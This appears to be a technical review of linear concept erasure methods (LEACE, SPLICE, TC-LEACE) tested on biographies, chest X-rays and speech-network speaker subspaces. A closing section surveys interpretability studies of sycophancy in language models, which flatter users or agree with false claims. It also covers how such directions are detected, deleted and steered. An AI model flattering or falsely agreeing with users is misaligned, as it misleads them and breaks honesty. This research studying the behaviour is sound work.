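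In the example with surgeons and nurses, c is 0.8, the correlation between the labels. Removing gender while protecting profession gives:

| Person | Share of sample | Original | After LEACE | After SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 45% | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| Female surgeon | 5% | (1, −1) | (1.8, 0) | (5, 4) |
| Male nurse | 5% | (−1, 1) | (−1.8, 0) | (−5, −4) |
| Female nurse | 45% | (−1, −1) | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.56, −0.44) |

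LEACE and SPLICE both give men and women the same average activation, (0, 0). LEACE shrinks the activations' covariance with profession from (1, 0.8) to (0.36, 0), while SPLICE leaves it at (1, 0.8). But SPLICE does this partly by pushing the few female surgeons and male nurses five times as far out along the profession axis. Because covariance is an average over the sample, preserving it doesn't preserve any particular person's activation.

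### When no such eraser exists

SPLICE requires the two whitened covariance subspaces to share only the zero vector. If they shared a nonzero vector, one constraint would require sending it to zero and the other would require leaving it unchanged.

For two binary concepts, the condition fails only when u and v lie on the same line. Then c is 1 or −1, and the formula divides by zero. Whitening doesn't change whether two vectors are parallel, so we can check this on the original activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the condition in that form. In the biographies, the condition would fail only if the average man differed from the average woman along the same line as the average surgeon differs from the average nurse.

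In the simplest case, SPLICE cannot protect one concept while removing another because their labels coincide. In the toy language, every "goes" is singular and every "walk" is plural, so the activations have the same averages whether they are grouped by verb or by number.

The condition can also fail when the labels differ. Suppose a network represents people's professions and nothing else related to gender. The average activations for men and women then differ only because men and women hold different jobs, so the gender difference lies along the profession difference, and there is no separate representation of gender to delete. With 28 professions, the protected subspace has up to 27 dimensions, and the gender difference must lie outside all of it to meet the condition.

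In activations with hundreds of dimensions, two concepts' directions are unlikely to coincide exactly unless the labels force them to. Directions that nearly coincide still cause a problem. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that a map must amplify other parts of the activation if it keeps one direction and deletes another close to it.

### The same predictions after retraining

SPLICE and LEACE both delete the covariance directions of the unwanted concept, and differ only in the subspace onto which they project the rest. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections delete the same subspace, linear classifiers retrained after each without regularization (a penalty on large weights) make identical predictions. For such a classifier, SPLICE therefore saves no information that LEACE loses.

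To prove this, let P and Q be two projections that send the same subspace to zero. For any activation x, the difference between x and Qx lies in that subspace, so P sends the difference to zero as well. Hence Px = P(Qx), so we can calculate P's output from Q's, and by the same argument Q's from P's. For any weights applied to one output, there are therefore weights that give the same scores on the other. If the training objective depends only on the scores, the same predictions are possible in both cases, and training ends with the same ones.

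In the table, each person's activation after LEACE depends only on profession minus 0.8 times gender. After SPLICE, it depends on the same number, multiplied by 2.8 and placed along a different line.

This limits what SPLICE can do about the asymmetry in the biographies, where erasing profession with LEACE raised the error on gender from 0.9 to 15.1 percent. The 15.1 percent came from new linear probes. If we fitted SPLICE on the same data to protect gender, unregularized probes would do exactly as badly as they do after LEACE.

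The choice between LEACE and SPLICE does matter when a classifier is retrained with regularization or when the model is frozen. In the example, a retrained classifier needs weights about 3.6 times as large on LEACE's output as on SPLICE's to produce the same scores, so regularization limits how much it uses the profession information LEACE left. In a frozen model, SPLICE keeps the average profession signal in the direction the later layers read, whereas LEACE may shrink the signal or change its direction. Language models are usually left frozen after an edit because retraining the later layers takes a lot of compute.

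### Biographies and pronouns

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE on the *Bias in Bios* collection by removing gender while protecting profession. They varied how strongly the two labels depended on each other. When they set this dependence to 0.9, LEACE kept 7% of the activations' covariance with profession. SAL, an eraser that deletes covariance directions by orthogonal projection, kept 0.1%. SPLICE kept all of it, as its construction guarantees.

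Profession accuracy is the more informative result. SPLICE preserved it better than the competing erasers did, but the gap almost vanished when the experimenters retrained the classifier with little regularization, as the theorem predicts. The size of SPLICE's advantage in such a test therefore depends on how strongly the classifier is regularized as well as on the eraser.

The pronoun experiment is closer to the frozen case. It used Winobias, a collection of sentences that each mention two workers and a pronoun. The task is to decide which worker the pronoun refers to. In "The surgeon called the nurse because she needed advice", "she" more plausibly refers to the surgeon, but a model that relies on stereotypes may choose the nurse. The collection covers 40 professions, and the experimenters used 792 sentences for training and 792 for testing.

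SPLICE gave the best results in two of the three Llama models tested. Performance got worse when it was applied to more layers. The guarantee covers the covariance at one layer, but not how later layers will respond to the changed activations. Success in two of three models is encouraging but not strong evidence that the method works in frozen language models generally.

### Gender within a profession

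Gender can still be readable within one profession after SPLICE. In the table, LEACE puts female surgeons at 1.8 on the first axis and male surgeons at 0.2, so anyone who knows that a person is a surgeon can read their gender perfectly from that axis. SPLICE leaves the same gap, on a larger scale.

He and colleagues prove that no eraser can avoid this and still keep a linear signal for a correlated task. Suppose a profession score depends only on profession, averaging s for surgeons and t for nurses. If 90 percent of men and 10 percent of women are surgeons, and the rest are nurses, the average score is 0.9s + 0.1t for men and 0.1s + 0.9t for women, a difference of 0.8(s − t). Hiding gender in the whole sample requires this difference to be zero, so s must equal t, and the score then carries no information about profession. A score that hides gender but still carries information about profession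 must therefore have different averages for male and female surgeons, or for male and female nurses.

A version of the result also holds for non-linear classifiers. If the erased activations are independent of gender but still carry information about profession, they must reveal something about gender to anyone who knows the profession.

Erasing a concept harms a task more when the task is more closely tied to that concept. Simai and colleagues simulated this by making one useful variable depend more and more on the concept to be erased. Their non-linear eraser kept recovery of the concept at chance level throughout. The dependent variable became gradually harder to recover, while two independent variables could still be recovered almost perfectly.

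He and colleagues argue that hiding gender from the whole sample is often the wrong aim. If a hospital shares data so that others can diagnose a disease, it has already accepted whatever the diagnosis implies about a patient. It should remove what the activations reveal beyond that. They split the covariance with the unwanted concept accordingly:

Cov(x, gender) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

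Here q is the share of surgeons, c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between activations and gender among nurses and among surgeons, μ₀ and μ₁ are the two professions' average activations, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are their shares of men. The last term comes entirely from the correlation between the labels. In the example, with gender coded as 0 or 1, the total covariance is (0.4, 0.5), of which (0.4, 0.32) comes through profession and (0, 0.18) comes from differences between men and women in the same job.

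The eraser TC-LEACE deletes only the directions c₀ and c₁. In the example, it maps every surgeon to (1, 0.8) and every nurse to (−1, −0.8), so profession is preserved and two people in the same job become indistinguishable. However, a probe can still predict gender from profession with 90 percent accuracy.

TC-LEACE would still be useful on a balanced sample, where the gender and profession labels are independent. If gender is encoded along one direction among nurses and another among surgeons, LEACE removes a single direction for both and leaves some gender information in at least one of the professions.

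He and colleagues tested the methods on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which is a common treatment for that condition. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88 percent showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of the rest. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the tube with an AUROC of about 0.885. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing.)

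After LEACE, an attack on the activations could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, so the activations revealed something about the tube that the diagnosis did not. An auditor could miss this leak because, across all patients, the attack did worse than the diagnosis alone at predicting the tube. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and its leakage among patients with the same diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

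They also derive a formula for how the diagnostic loss is distributed across patient comparisons, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread. Suppose a classifier separates sick from healthy patients with an AUROC of 0.95 among people with the same tube status. At the correlation in the X-rays, erasing the tube lowers the AUROC to about 0.65 when comparing sick patients with a tube to healthy patients without one, and raises it above 0.99 when comparing sick patients without a tube to healthy patients with one. The loss outweighs the gain because pairs that fit the correlation are far more common.

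On photographs of faces, the formula's predictions tracked the measured losses across 85 pairs of attributes. In all four vision models tested, LEACE left information about the hidden attribute among people with the same task label. TC-LEACE helped mainly where the two attributes were strongly correlated.

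## Speech sounds and speaker identity

Gender and profession are hard to separate in the biographies partly because their labels are correlated. Speech sounds and speaker identity mostly avoid this problem. Nearly every English speaker uses every English speech sound, so knowing who is talking barely helps predict which sound comes next. Deleting one concept largely spares the other, but nobody has found a small subspace that holds all the information about who is speaking. This suggests that correlated labels are not the only obstacle to deleting one concept completely while leaving another intact.

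### Why a network might keep them apart

*Functional characterization of human Heschl’s gyrus in response to natural speech*, a study of the auditory cortex, points out that a listener has to ignore differences between voices to recognize a word but needs those differences to recognize a person. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, argue that a network that predicts speech well should also separate phonetic information from speaker information, because the two vary independently in the process that produces speech. They expected the subspaces to be orthogonal, though their argument doesn't strictly require this, since suitable weights can also separate directions that aren't orthogonal.

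Training can also favor speech sounds over speakers. HuBERT, a widely used speech network, learns from recordings without transcripts. It receives a recording with parts hidden and predicts the category of each hidden 20-millisecond frame. In the first round of training, the categories are clusters of simple acoustic measurements. After that, the experimenters cluster the trained network's activations and train a new network to predict those clusters.

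In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) found that HuBERT's final layers correlated more with speech sounds and words, and less with speakers, after the second round of training than after the first. Replacing HuBERT's training objective with that of wav2vec 2.0, another speech network, had no comparable effect. Huo and Dunbar suggest that the correlation with speakers falls because the acoustic measurements used to form the first categories already leave out much of what distinguishes voices, and because each training recording has only one speaker, so the network never compares voices directly.

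### Nearly orthogonal subspaces

Liu and colleagues tested their hypothesis on networks that predict the next moments of a recording. The largest represents each frame with 512 numbers. They averaged its activations for each of 40 speakers and for each of 39 speech sounds, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which each set of averages varied most. The cosine between each of the top 20 speaker directions and its closest speech-sound direction averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26.

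Those cosines are weaker evidence than they look, because in 512 dimensions the closest of 39 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.11. Untrained networks are a better baseline than random directions, because their activations don't spread evenly over all dimensions. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues found in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) that the leading speaker and speech-sound directions of an untrained network were strongly aligned. They also deleted speaker directions one at a time and measured how much of the variance between the speech-sound averages remained. More of it remained in all six trained networks they tested, including HuBERT, than in untrained ones.

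Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, found the same near-orthogonality in networks trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese. They also tested whether independence causes it, using lexical tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words in some languages. Tones depend slightly on the sounds around them. In their recordings, this dependence increased from Mandarin to Vietnamese to Thai, and so did the overlap between the tone and speech-sound subspaces.

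Three languages are too few to be conclusive, and the method itself could produce that order. If a tone occurs more often with certain sounds, its average activation shifts toward theirs, just as the average for nurses shifts toward the average for women, and the two subspaces can overlap for that reason alone. Consistent with this explanation, the language of the test recordings affected the overlap more than the training language did.

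Liu and colleagues also deleted all 40 speaker directions. This raised a probe's error in naming the speaker from 0.45 to 82.3 percent but hardly changed its error on speech sounds (25.2 percent before, 25.4 after). When they estimated the directions from 251 other people and deleted 57 of those directions, the speaker error rose only to 65.5 percent, so the probe still picked the right speaker out of 40 about a third of the time.

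None of these studies tested what a probe could decode from the speaker subspace, or whether a probe could still identify speakers after speech sounds were deleted. They also used only one method of estimating a subspace.

### All four measures in HuBERT

Naowarat and colleagues used HuBERT's eleventh layer, which works best for tasks involving speech sounds and has 768 numbers per frame. They estimated the subspaces from five hours of audiobook recordings by 40 speakers. For the probes, they used 40 other speakers, with 240 minutes of speech for training and another 100 for testing. Both sets of recordings contained the same 39 speech sounds.

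They compared the four estimators from the biography experiments with the one Liu and colleagues used, the principal directions of the label averages. The random subspaces have one dimension per label. All figures are percentages, and purity and interference are again error rates for the other concept.

| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speech sounds**: best possible | 87.8 | 7.8 | 97.3 | 20.1 |
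| Random | 57.9 | 87.6 | 92.5 | 22.5 |
| Logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 22.6 |
| Discriminant analysis | 82.5 | 86.0 | 94.6 | 22.0 |
| Principal directions | 76.6 | 29.6 | 94.6 | 21.1 |
| Covariance | 76.6 | 29.6 | 94.8 | 21.1 |
| LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| **Speakers**: best possible | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 12.2 |
| Random | 7.5 | 77.4 | 42.3 | 12.4 |
| Logistic regression | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 12.4 |
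| Discriminant analysis | 48.8 | 63.6 | 88.3 | 12.4 |
| Principal directions | 18.1 | 54.3 | 38.7 | 12.5 |
| Covariance | 18.0 | 54.4 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |

LEACE does best overall, but it works much better for speech sounds than for speakers. A probe restricted to its speech-sound subspace is nearly as accurate as one that uses the whole activation, and deleting that subspace removes about 73 percent of the probe's advantage over a constant guess. Containment is comparatively good, but accuracy after the deletion is still 29.6 percent, far above the 7.8 percent of a constant guess. Deleting the speaker subspace removes only a third of the advantage, and a probe still correctly identifies which of 40 people is speaking from a single frame more than half the time.

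The principal directions of the speaker averages have poor purity even though they are nearly orthogonal to those of the speech sounds. A probe restricted to the speaker directions identifies the speech sound with 61.3 percent accuracy, slightly better than the 57.7 percent it gets from a random subspace of the same size. A random 40-dimensional subspace contains only about 5 percent of any direction's squared length, but this is enough to identify most sounds because noise shrinks along with the signal. Near-orthogonality shows that the speaker subspace contains little of the speech-sound variance, but a probe may still be able to identify the sound from it.

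Deleting either concept hardly affects the other. With LEACE, the error on speech sounds rises by 0.3 points when speaker identity is deleted, and the error on speaker identity rises by 1.1 points when speech sounds are deleted. Erasing profession damaged gender, but there is no sign of similar damage here. However, this is a weak test of separability because the eraser leaves most of the speaker information in place.

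No layer of HuBERT has a speaker subspace that contains speaker identity well. Speaker retention under LEACE is higher in the early layers, but so is leakage.

### More speakers and more dimensions

Naowarat and colleagues suspected that the speaker subspace was overfitted to the 40 people used to estimate it. To check, they fitted LEACE on the same recordings they used to train the probes. Leakage fell to 2.7 percent, the accuracy of a constant guess, and the error on speech sounds was only 12.4 percent. Forty dimensions are therefore enough to hide 40 known speakers without damaging speech sounds, but it is harder to hide speakers who were not in the data used to fit LEACE.

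They then estimated the subspace from 1,172 speakers and varied the number of dimensions, testing on the same 40 new people as before:

| Dimensions deleted | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 400 | 76.7 | 8.7 | 44.9 | 15.2 |
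| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 600 | 78.3 | 5.3 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| 768 (whole layer) | 80.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 92.1 |

With 40 dimensions removed, using about 29 times as many speakers lowers leakage from 54.4 to 39.7 percent. Removing more dimensions lowers it much further, but leakage falls to the level of a constant guess only when the entire layer is removed.

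No exact solution removes less, because a linear eraser must delete every difference between the speakers' average activations. With 1,172 speakers, those differences can span up to 1,171 dimensions, and the layer has only 768. When they span all 768, hiding every speaker exactly means deleting the entire activation. A deletion that spares speech sounds can hide most of the differences between speakers, but not all of them.

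A partial deletion of 500 dimensions removes 65 percent of the layer but raises the error on speech sounds only from 12.2 to 17.1 percent. But a probe on the deleted subspace identifies the speech sound 69.8 percent of the time, so that subspace is hardly specific to speakers. At 600 dimensions, a probe identifies speech sounds about equally well from the deleted subspace (81.0 percent accuracy) and from what remains (78.7 percent).

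HuBERT must therefore encode speech sounds with a lot of redundancy. This weakens the case that the two concepts are separate, because speech sounds might also survive the loss of 500 random directions, and the experiment did not remove that many random directions for comparison. The redundancy runs out beyond 600 dimensions, since removing 700 instead of 600 lowers leakage by 1.6 points but raises the error on speech sounds by 15.3 points. Someone who needs a usable speech recognizer might well stop at 200 dimensions, where interference is only a point above its minimum, and accept that a probe can still identify the speaker from a single frame one time in six or seven.

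Experiments on voice conversion, which makes a recording of one person sound like another, also suggest that speakers take up more dimensions than speech sounds. In *LinearVC*, Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) split the activations of a layer in WavLM, a network related to HuBERT, into content shared by all speakers and a separate linear map for each speaker. The layer has 1,024 numbers per frame. Sixteen dimensions of shared content were enough to produce intelligible speech. Imitating the target voice well took about 100, and above 200 the imitation got worse, probably because the shared content then included some of the original speaker's voice.

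They also found that adding the same vector to every frame only partly converts one voice into another. A speaker-verification system told the converted voice from the real target with an error rate of only 7.7 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. Rotating the activations instead raised the error rate to 27.7 percent. A rotation moves different speech sounds by different amounts, so this improvement shows that some differences between two speakers depend on the sound they are making. LEACE equalizes each speaker's average over all sounds, so it can leave such differences in place, much as it leaves gender differences within a profession.

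### Concepts with no fixed list of values

Speaker identity seems to take up few dimensions when the test uses a fixed group of people. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, compressed HuBERT's activations to 32 dimensions and still distinguished 20 known speakers with 99.0 percent accuracy. They averaged the activations over each utterance, which makes the task easier than identifying a speaker from one frame. But a subspace that separates those 20 people may not contain the information needed to distinguish other speakers.

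Directions for some voice traits should also apply to new speakers. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) found in *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* that the direction along which speakers vary most in WavLM is strongly associated with pitch and gender. They used 1,596 speakers because estimates of such directions are unstable with fewer. Almost any sample of 40 people would reveal a direction for pitch but might miss rarer traits, which could be why the first dimensions remove so much leakage and later ones so little.

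LEACE's guarantee covers only the averages in its fitting data. The averages of 40 speakers differ along at most 39 directions, so LEACE can leave in place whatever distinguishes a new speaker along other directions. For a concept with a fixed list of values, new data only shifts the averages a little. In the face experiments by He and colleagues, where each attribute was either present or absent, linear probes after LEACE had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and only 0.538 to 0.554 on photographs of new people. With speaker identity, every new person is a new value of the concept. Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with other open-ended concepts, such as the identity of a face.

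Non-linear methods have this problem too. *Universal Semantic Disentangled Privacy-preserving Speech Representation Learning* (2025) warns that training a network against a speaker classifier guarantees nothing for unseen speakers, because the classifier has learned only a limited set. To address this, it adds random noise to the representation, which gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on a list of known speakers.

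Another approach is to specify what to keep instead of what to delete. In *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis*, Torres, Roebel and Obin (2026) trained a network to rebuild recordings from various representations and used a speaker verification system to compare the results with the original speakers. Speech rebuilt from HuBERT's activations kept the speaker's identity almost perfectly, with a verification error rate of 1.3 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for real recordings. When they first converted the activations into a code trained for transcription, with only 256 possible symbols per frame, the error rate rose to 46.6 percent, close to guessing.

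Hiding the speaker required both the transcription training and the small code. Without the limit on symbols, the error rate was 8.6 percent, and with a 256-symbol code trained only to reproduce HuBERT's activations, it was 15.7 percent. This method also damaged the speech. The share of words that a speech recognizer transcribed differently from the original rose from 0.5 to 2.7 percent. The correlation between the original and rebuilt pitch contours fell from 0.94 to 0.33, so the rebuilt speech lost much of the speaker's intonation.

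## Agreement and praise in sycophantic language models

The concepts in the earlier sections were mostly facts about an input, such as who is speaking, but researchers also look for directions that carry a model's own behavior. Sycophancy is a common test case. A language model is sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of the truth. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, argue that flattery, false agreement and agreement with users who are correct are three behaviors with separate directions. Much other research treats sycophancy as one tendency with one direction. If that is right, deleting the direction would remove flattery and false agreement together, and it might also stop the model from agreeing with users who are correct.

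### Three behaviors

If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, that is sycophantic agreement, because the claim is false. If the user claims that the answer is 6 and the model agrees, that is genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the answer is right. One response can contain praise and either kind of agreement.

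A model that can't subtract might also answer 5, so Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. The model had to be right in at least 80 percent of 50 samples and rate the right answer about 2.7 times as likely as any other. There is no such test for whether praise is deserved, so their prompts introduce the user as a professor, which makes it insincere to call the user brilliant for simple subtraction.

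The researchers built nine datasets, one of arithmetic and eight of factual statements, such as which country a city is in. They varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently, which avoids the correlated labels that caused problems in the biographies. Agreement and praise probably overlap more in real conversations. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up, finds that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of what the user has produced, and calling a wrong answer excellent is both praise and agreement.

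### From nine datasets to a subspace

For each behavior and dataset, Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at every layer, contrasting responses that show the behavior with those that don't. They used the activation at the token that ends the response. At each layer, they scaled a behavior's nine directions, one from each dataset, to length 1 and applied singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions spanning the same space and ranks them by how much of the nine they capture. That space is the behavior's subspace, and it has at most nine dimensions. To compare angles, they used only the top-ranked direction.

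The detection score for a behavior was the dot product of an activation with that behavior's difference-in-means direction. AUROC measures how well these scores rank responses with the behavior above those without it. In Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, praise was detectable by layer 8. The two kinds of agreement reached an AUROC of only 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15, but exceeded 0.97 in layers 20 to 30.

These scores use the activation at the last token of a finished response. By then the model has processed the claim, the answer and any praise, so the activation can reflect what the response contains without having caused the model to write it.

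Predicting sycophancy in advance is harder. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) tested whether activations from just before a reply predict if a model will give in when a user challenges its correct answer. In a pilot with 52 examples, a difference-in-means direction seemed to work, with an AUROC of 0.81, but the AUROC was 0.53 on questions not used to compute the direction. With more data, the best AUROCs for the two models were 0.58 and 0.55, although the same procedure detected perfectly whether the user had challenged the answer. Both models are small, so prediction may work better in larger ones.

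### The two kinds of agreement split in the middle layers

In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement have a cosine of about 0.99. They begin to diverge around layer 10, reach a cosine of about 0.07 by layer 25, and partly converge again from layer 30. The praise direction has a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

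In their test of Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier applied to the early layers confused agreement with disagreement in only 80 of 40,000 responses, but it told the two kinds of agreement apart just 53 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent in the late layers. This order makes sense because a network can detect agreement by comparing the user's number with the answer, but it must calculate 18 − 12 to distinguish the two kinds.

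Two shared features can produce a cosine near zero, even though such a value suggests two unrelated ones. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. The second is s if the model agrees with a true answer, −s if it agrees with a false one, and 0 if it disagrees. As in the Llama test, let a quarter of the responses be sycophantic agreement, a quarter genuine agreement and half disagreement.

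Sycophantic agreement is then at (1, −s), and the other responses average (−1/3, s/3), so the difference in means points along (1, −s). For genuine agreement it points along (1, s). The cosine between them is

(1 − s²) / (1 + s²)

This is 0.99 when s is 0.07 and 0.07 when s is 0.93. The measured divergence could therefore mean that a truth signal grows from 7 to 93 percent of the strength of a shared agreement signal, and the later realignment could mean that the truth signal weakens again.

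Other studies disagree about how much of a sycophancy direction represents truth. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied attention heads, which move information between tokens, in twelve models. In heads that responded to both false statements and mistaken users, the directions for the two had cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.81. This comparison already involved truth, because the sycophancy direction contrasted users who were wrong with users who were right. Deleting that direction from Llama 3.3 70B raised sycophancy by 27 percentage points, presumably because it removed the signal that the user was wrong.

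Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, labeled a response sycophantic if the model abandoned a correct answer when challenged. Their direction for sycophancy had an average cosine of only −0.22 with a direction for truthfulness. Pushing a model toward truthfulness improved its accuracy but did not make it less likely to give in. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that probes for truth work across most kinds of statement but fail on sycophantic lies.

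### Deleting a subspace and scoring again

Vennemeyer and colleagues also deleted each behavior's subspace by orthogonal projection and recomputed the scores. Each behavior became undetectable when they deleted its own subspace, but in the later layers it remained detectable when they deleted another behavior's.

The first result follows from the algebra. Let the columns of U be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the deleted subspace, so the projection is P = I − UUᵀ. It turns an activation h into Ph. Because P is symmetric, the new score along a direction w is

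(Ph) · w = h · (Pw)

Deleting the subspace from the activation therefore has the same effect on the score as deleting it from w. Vennemeyer and colleagues kept the original w, which is one of the directions used to build its own behavior's subspace. Hence Pw = 0 and every response scores zero, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. They report 0.44 to 0.55 for sycophantic agreement, a spread that rounding errors could produce. The scores would also all be zero if w were random, or if the network stored ten other copies of the behavior.

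It is more informative that the other behaviors remain detectable, because the construction does not guarantee it. Deleting the subspace for genuine agreement removes up to nine directions, and any of them could overlap with the direction for sycophantic agreement. In layers 1 to 10 they do, and deleting either kind of agreement makes the other harder to detect. In later layers each kind remains detectable when the other is deleted, and praise remains detectable in every layer. This extends the cosine result from the top-ranked directions to whole subspaces, but it still measures only the angles between them.

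A probe retrained after the deletion would measure leakage, but Vennemeyer and colleagues don't report one. The deleted subspace contains the difference in means, so by the theorem behind LEACE, no linear probe could beat a constant guess on the responses used to compute that difference. New responses would probably show some leakage, as the biographies did.

That guarantee covers only the label used in the calculation, sycophantic agreement versus everything else. In the two-coordinate example with s = 1, deleting the direction (1, −1) moves sycophantic agreement to (0, 0) and disagreement to (−0.5, −0.5), while genuine agreement stays at (1, 1). Sycophantic agreement is now exactly at the average of the other responses, so no linear probe can separate it from them as a group. But a probe trained only on responses that agree with the user would still separate sycophantic from genuine agreement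 perfectly. I would run that probe first, since the paper is about that distinction.

### Steering one behavior at a time

We can't tell from angles whether the model uses a direction. Genadi and colleagues detected sycophancy with 99.6 percent accuracy from one layer of Gemma-3-4B, but pushing activations along probe directions at this kind of site left the share of abandoned answers at about 41 percent. Pushing the activations of selected attention heads along probe directions cut it to 34 percent.

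Vennemeyer and colleagues tested their directions by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations as the model runs. They steered one layer at a time. The table gives, in percentage points, the average change across layers in the target behavior and the average of the largest change in either of the other two behaviors.

| Model | Direction | Change in target | Largest other change |
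|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The averages include layers where steering has very little effect. In Qwen3-30B the effects first appear around layer 20, after the two kinds of agreement have begun to separate. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports a similar depth for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose preference shifts from the correct answer to the user's at about layer 19.

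The small cross-effects are good evidence that praise is separate from agreement, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered models already agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore added the direction for sycophantic agreement and subtracted the one for genuine agreement. A single agreement direction would have given the same result, because adding it could only increase agreement with false claims and subtracting it could only reduce agreement with true ones.

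A harder test, in which both kinds of agreement could rise or fall, used questions that invite common misconceptions, with no knowledge filter. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with a false claim in 49.8 percent of its answers and with a true one in 6.2 percent. Adding the direction for genuine agreement raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9, which would be hard to explain if a single direction controlled both. Subtracting the direction for sycophantic agreement lowered sycophantic agreement by 4.5 points and genuine agreement by 0.2. These effects are small, given that the multiplier was 32, compared with 4 in the main experiment.

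Results were mixed in conversations where the user kept pressing a false belief. The sycophantic agreement direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine agreement direction. But the two directions increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

Steering also can't distinguish a dedicated feature for sycophantic agreement from a combination of agreement and falsehood. In the two-coordinate example with s = 1, adding a multiple of (1, −1) raises the score for sycophantic agreement and leaves the score for genuine agreement unchanged, even though both scores use the same two features.

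Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed the other two behaviors' subspaces before steering, and steering still selectively changed the target behavior. Directions can fail this kind of test, as *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found for directions that change how much risk a model takes or says it would take. Removing overlapping directions preserved 92 percent of the effect on the model's choices, but one set of directions kept only 7 percent of its effect on the model's self-descriptions.

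### Enough to cause a behavior, but not needed for it

A direction is sufficient for a behavior if adding it produces the behavior, and necessary if removing it stops the behavior. Steering mainly tests sufficiency. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) tested both in *Gotta Catch them all* and got very different results for the two tests.

Gemma-2-9B received 948 short scenes involving social pressure, such as a respected doctor praising a patient who has doubts about her treatment. The prompt instructed the model to play either a neutral person or someone who gives in out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The three kinds of giving in looked much alike in the output. A language model choosing among five personas (these three, the neutral one and an anti-sycophantic one) picked the right one 57.8 percent of the time. A linear probe on the activations was right every time from layer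 14 on.

The probe might have detected only the wording of the persona prompts. When Jain and colleagues dropped those prompts and used scenes written to invite each kind of response, a probe at layer 18 was still right 96.7 percent of the time. They acknowledge that it may have detected patterns in the scenes' wording.

To compare the three modes, they subtracted the neutral persona's activation for the same scene from each mode's activation. At layer 18, the average difference vectors for the three modes pointed in similar directions, with cosines of 0.63 to 0.87 between them. Directions common to all three modes accounted for about 40 percent of the variance in the difference vectors.

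Some of that overlap comes from the shared baseline. If four activations are equally far from one another, subtracting one from each of the other three gives vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.5. Vennemeyer and colleagues instead subtract from each activation the average of the other three, which would give pairwise cosines of −1/3. The cosines in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

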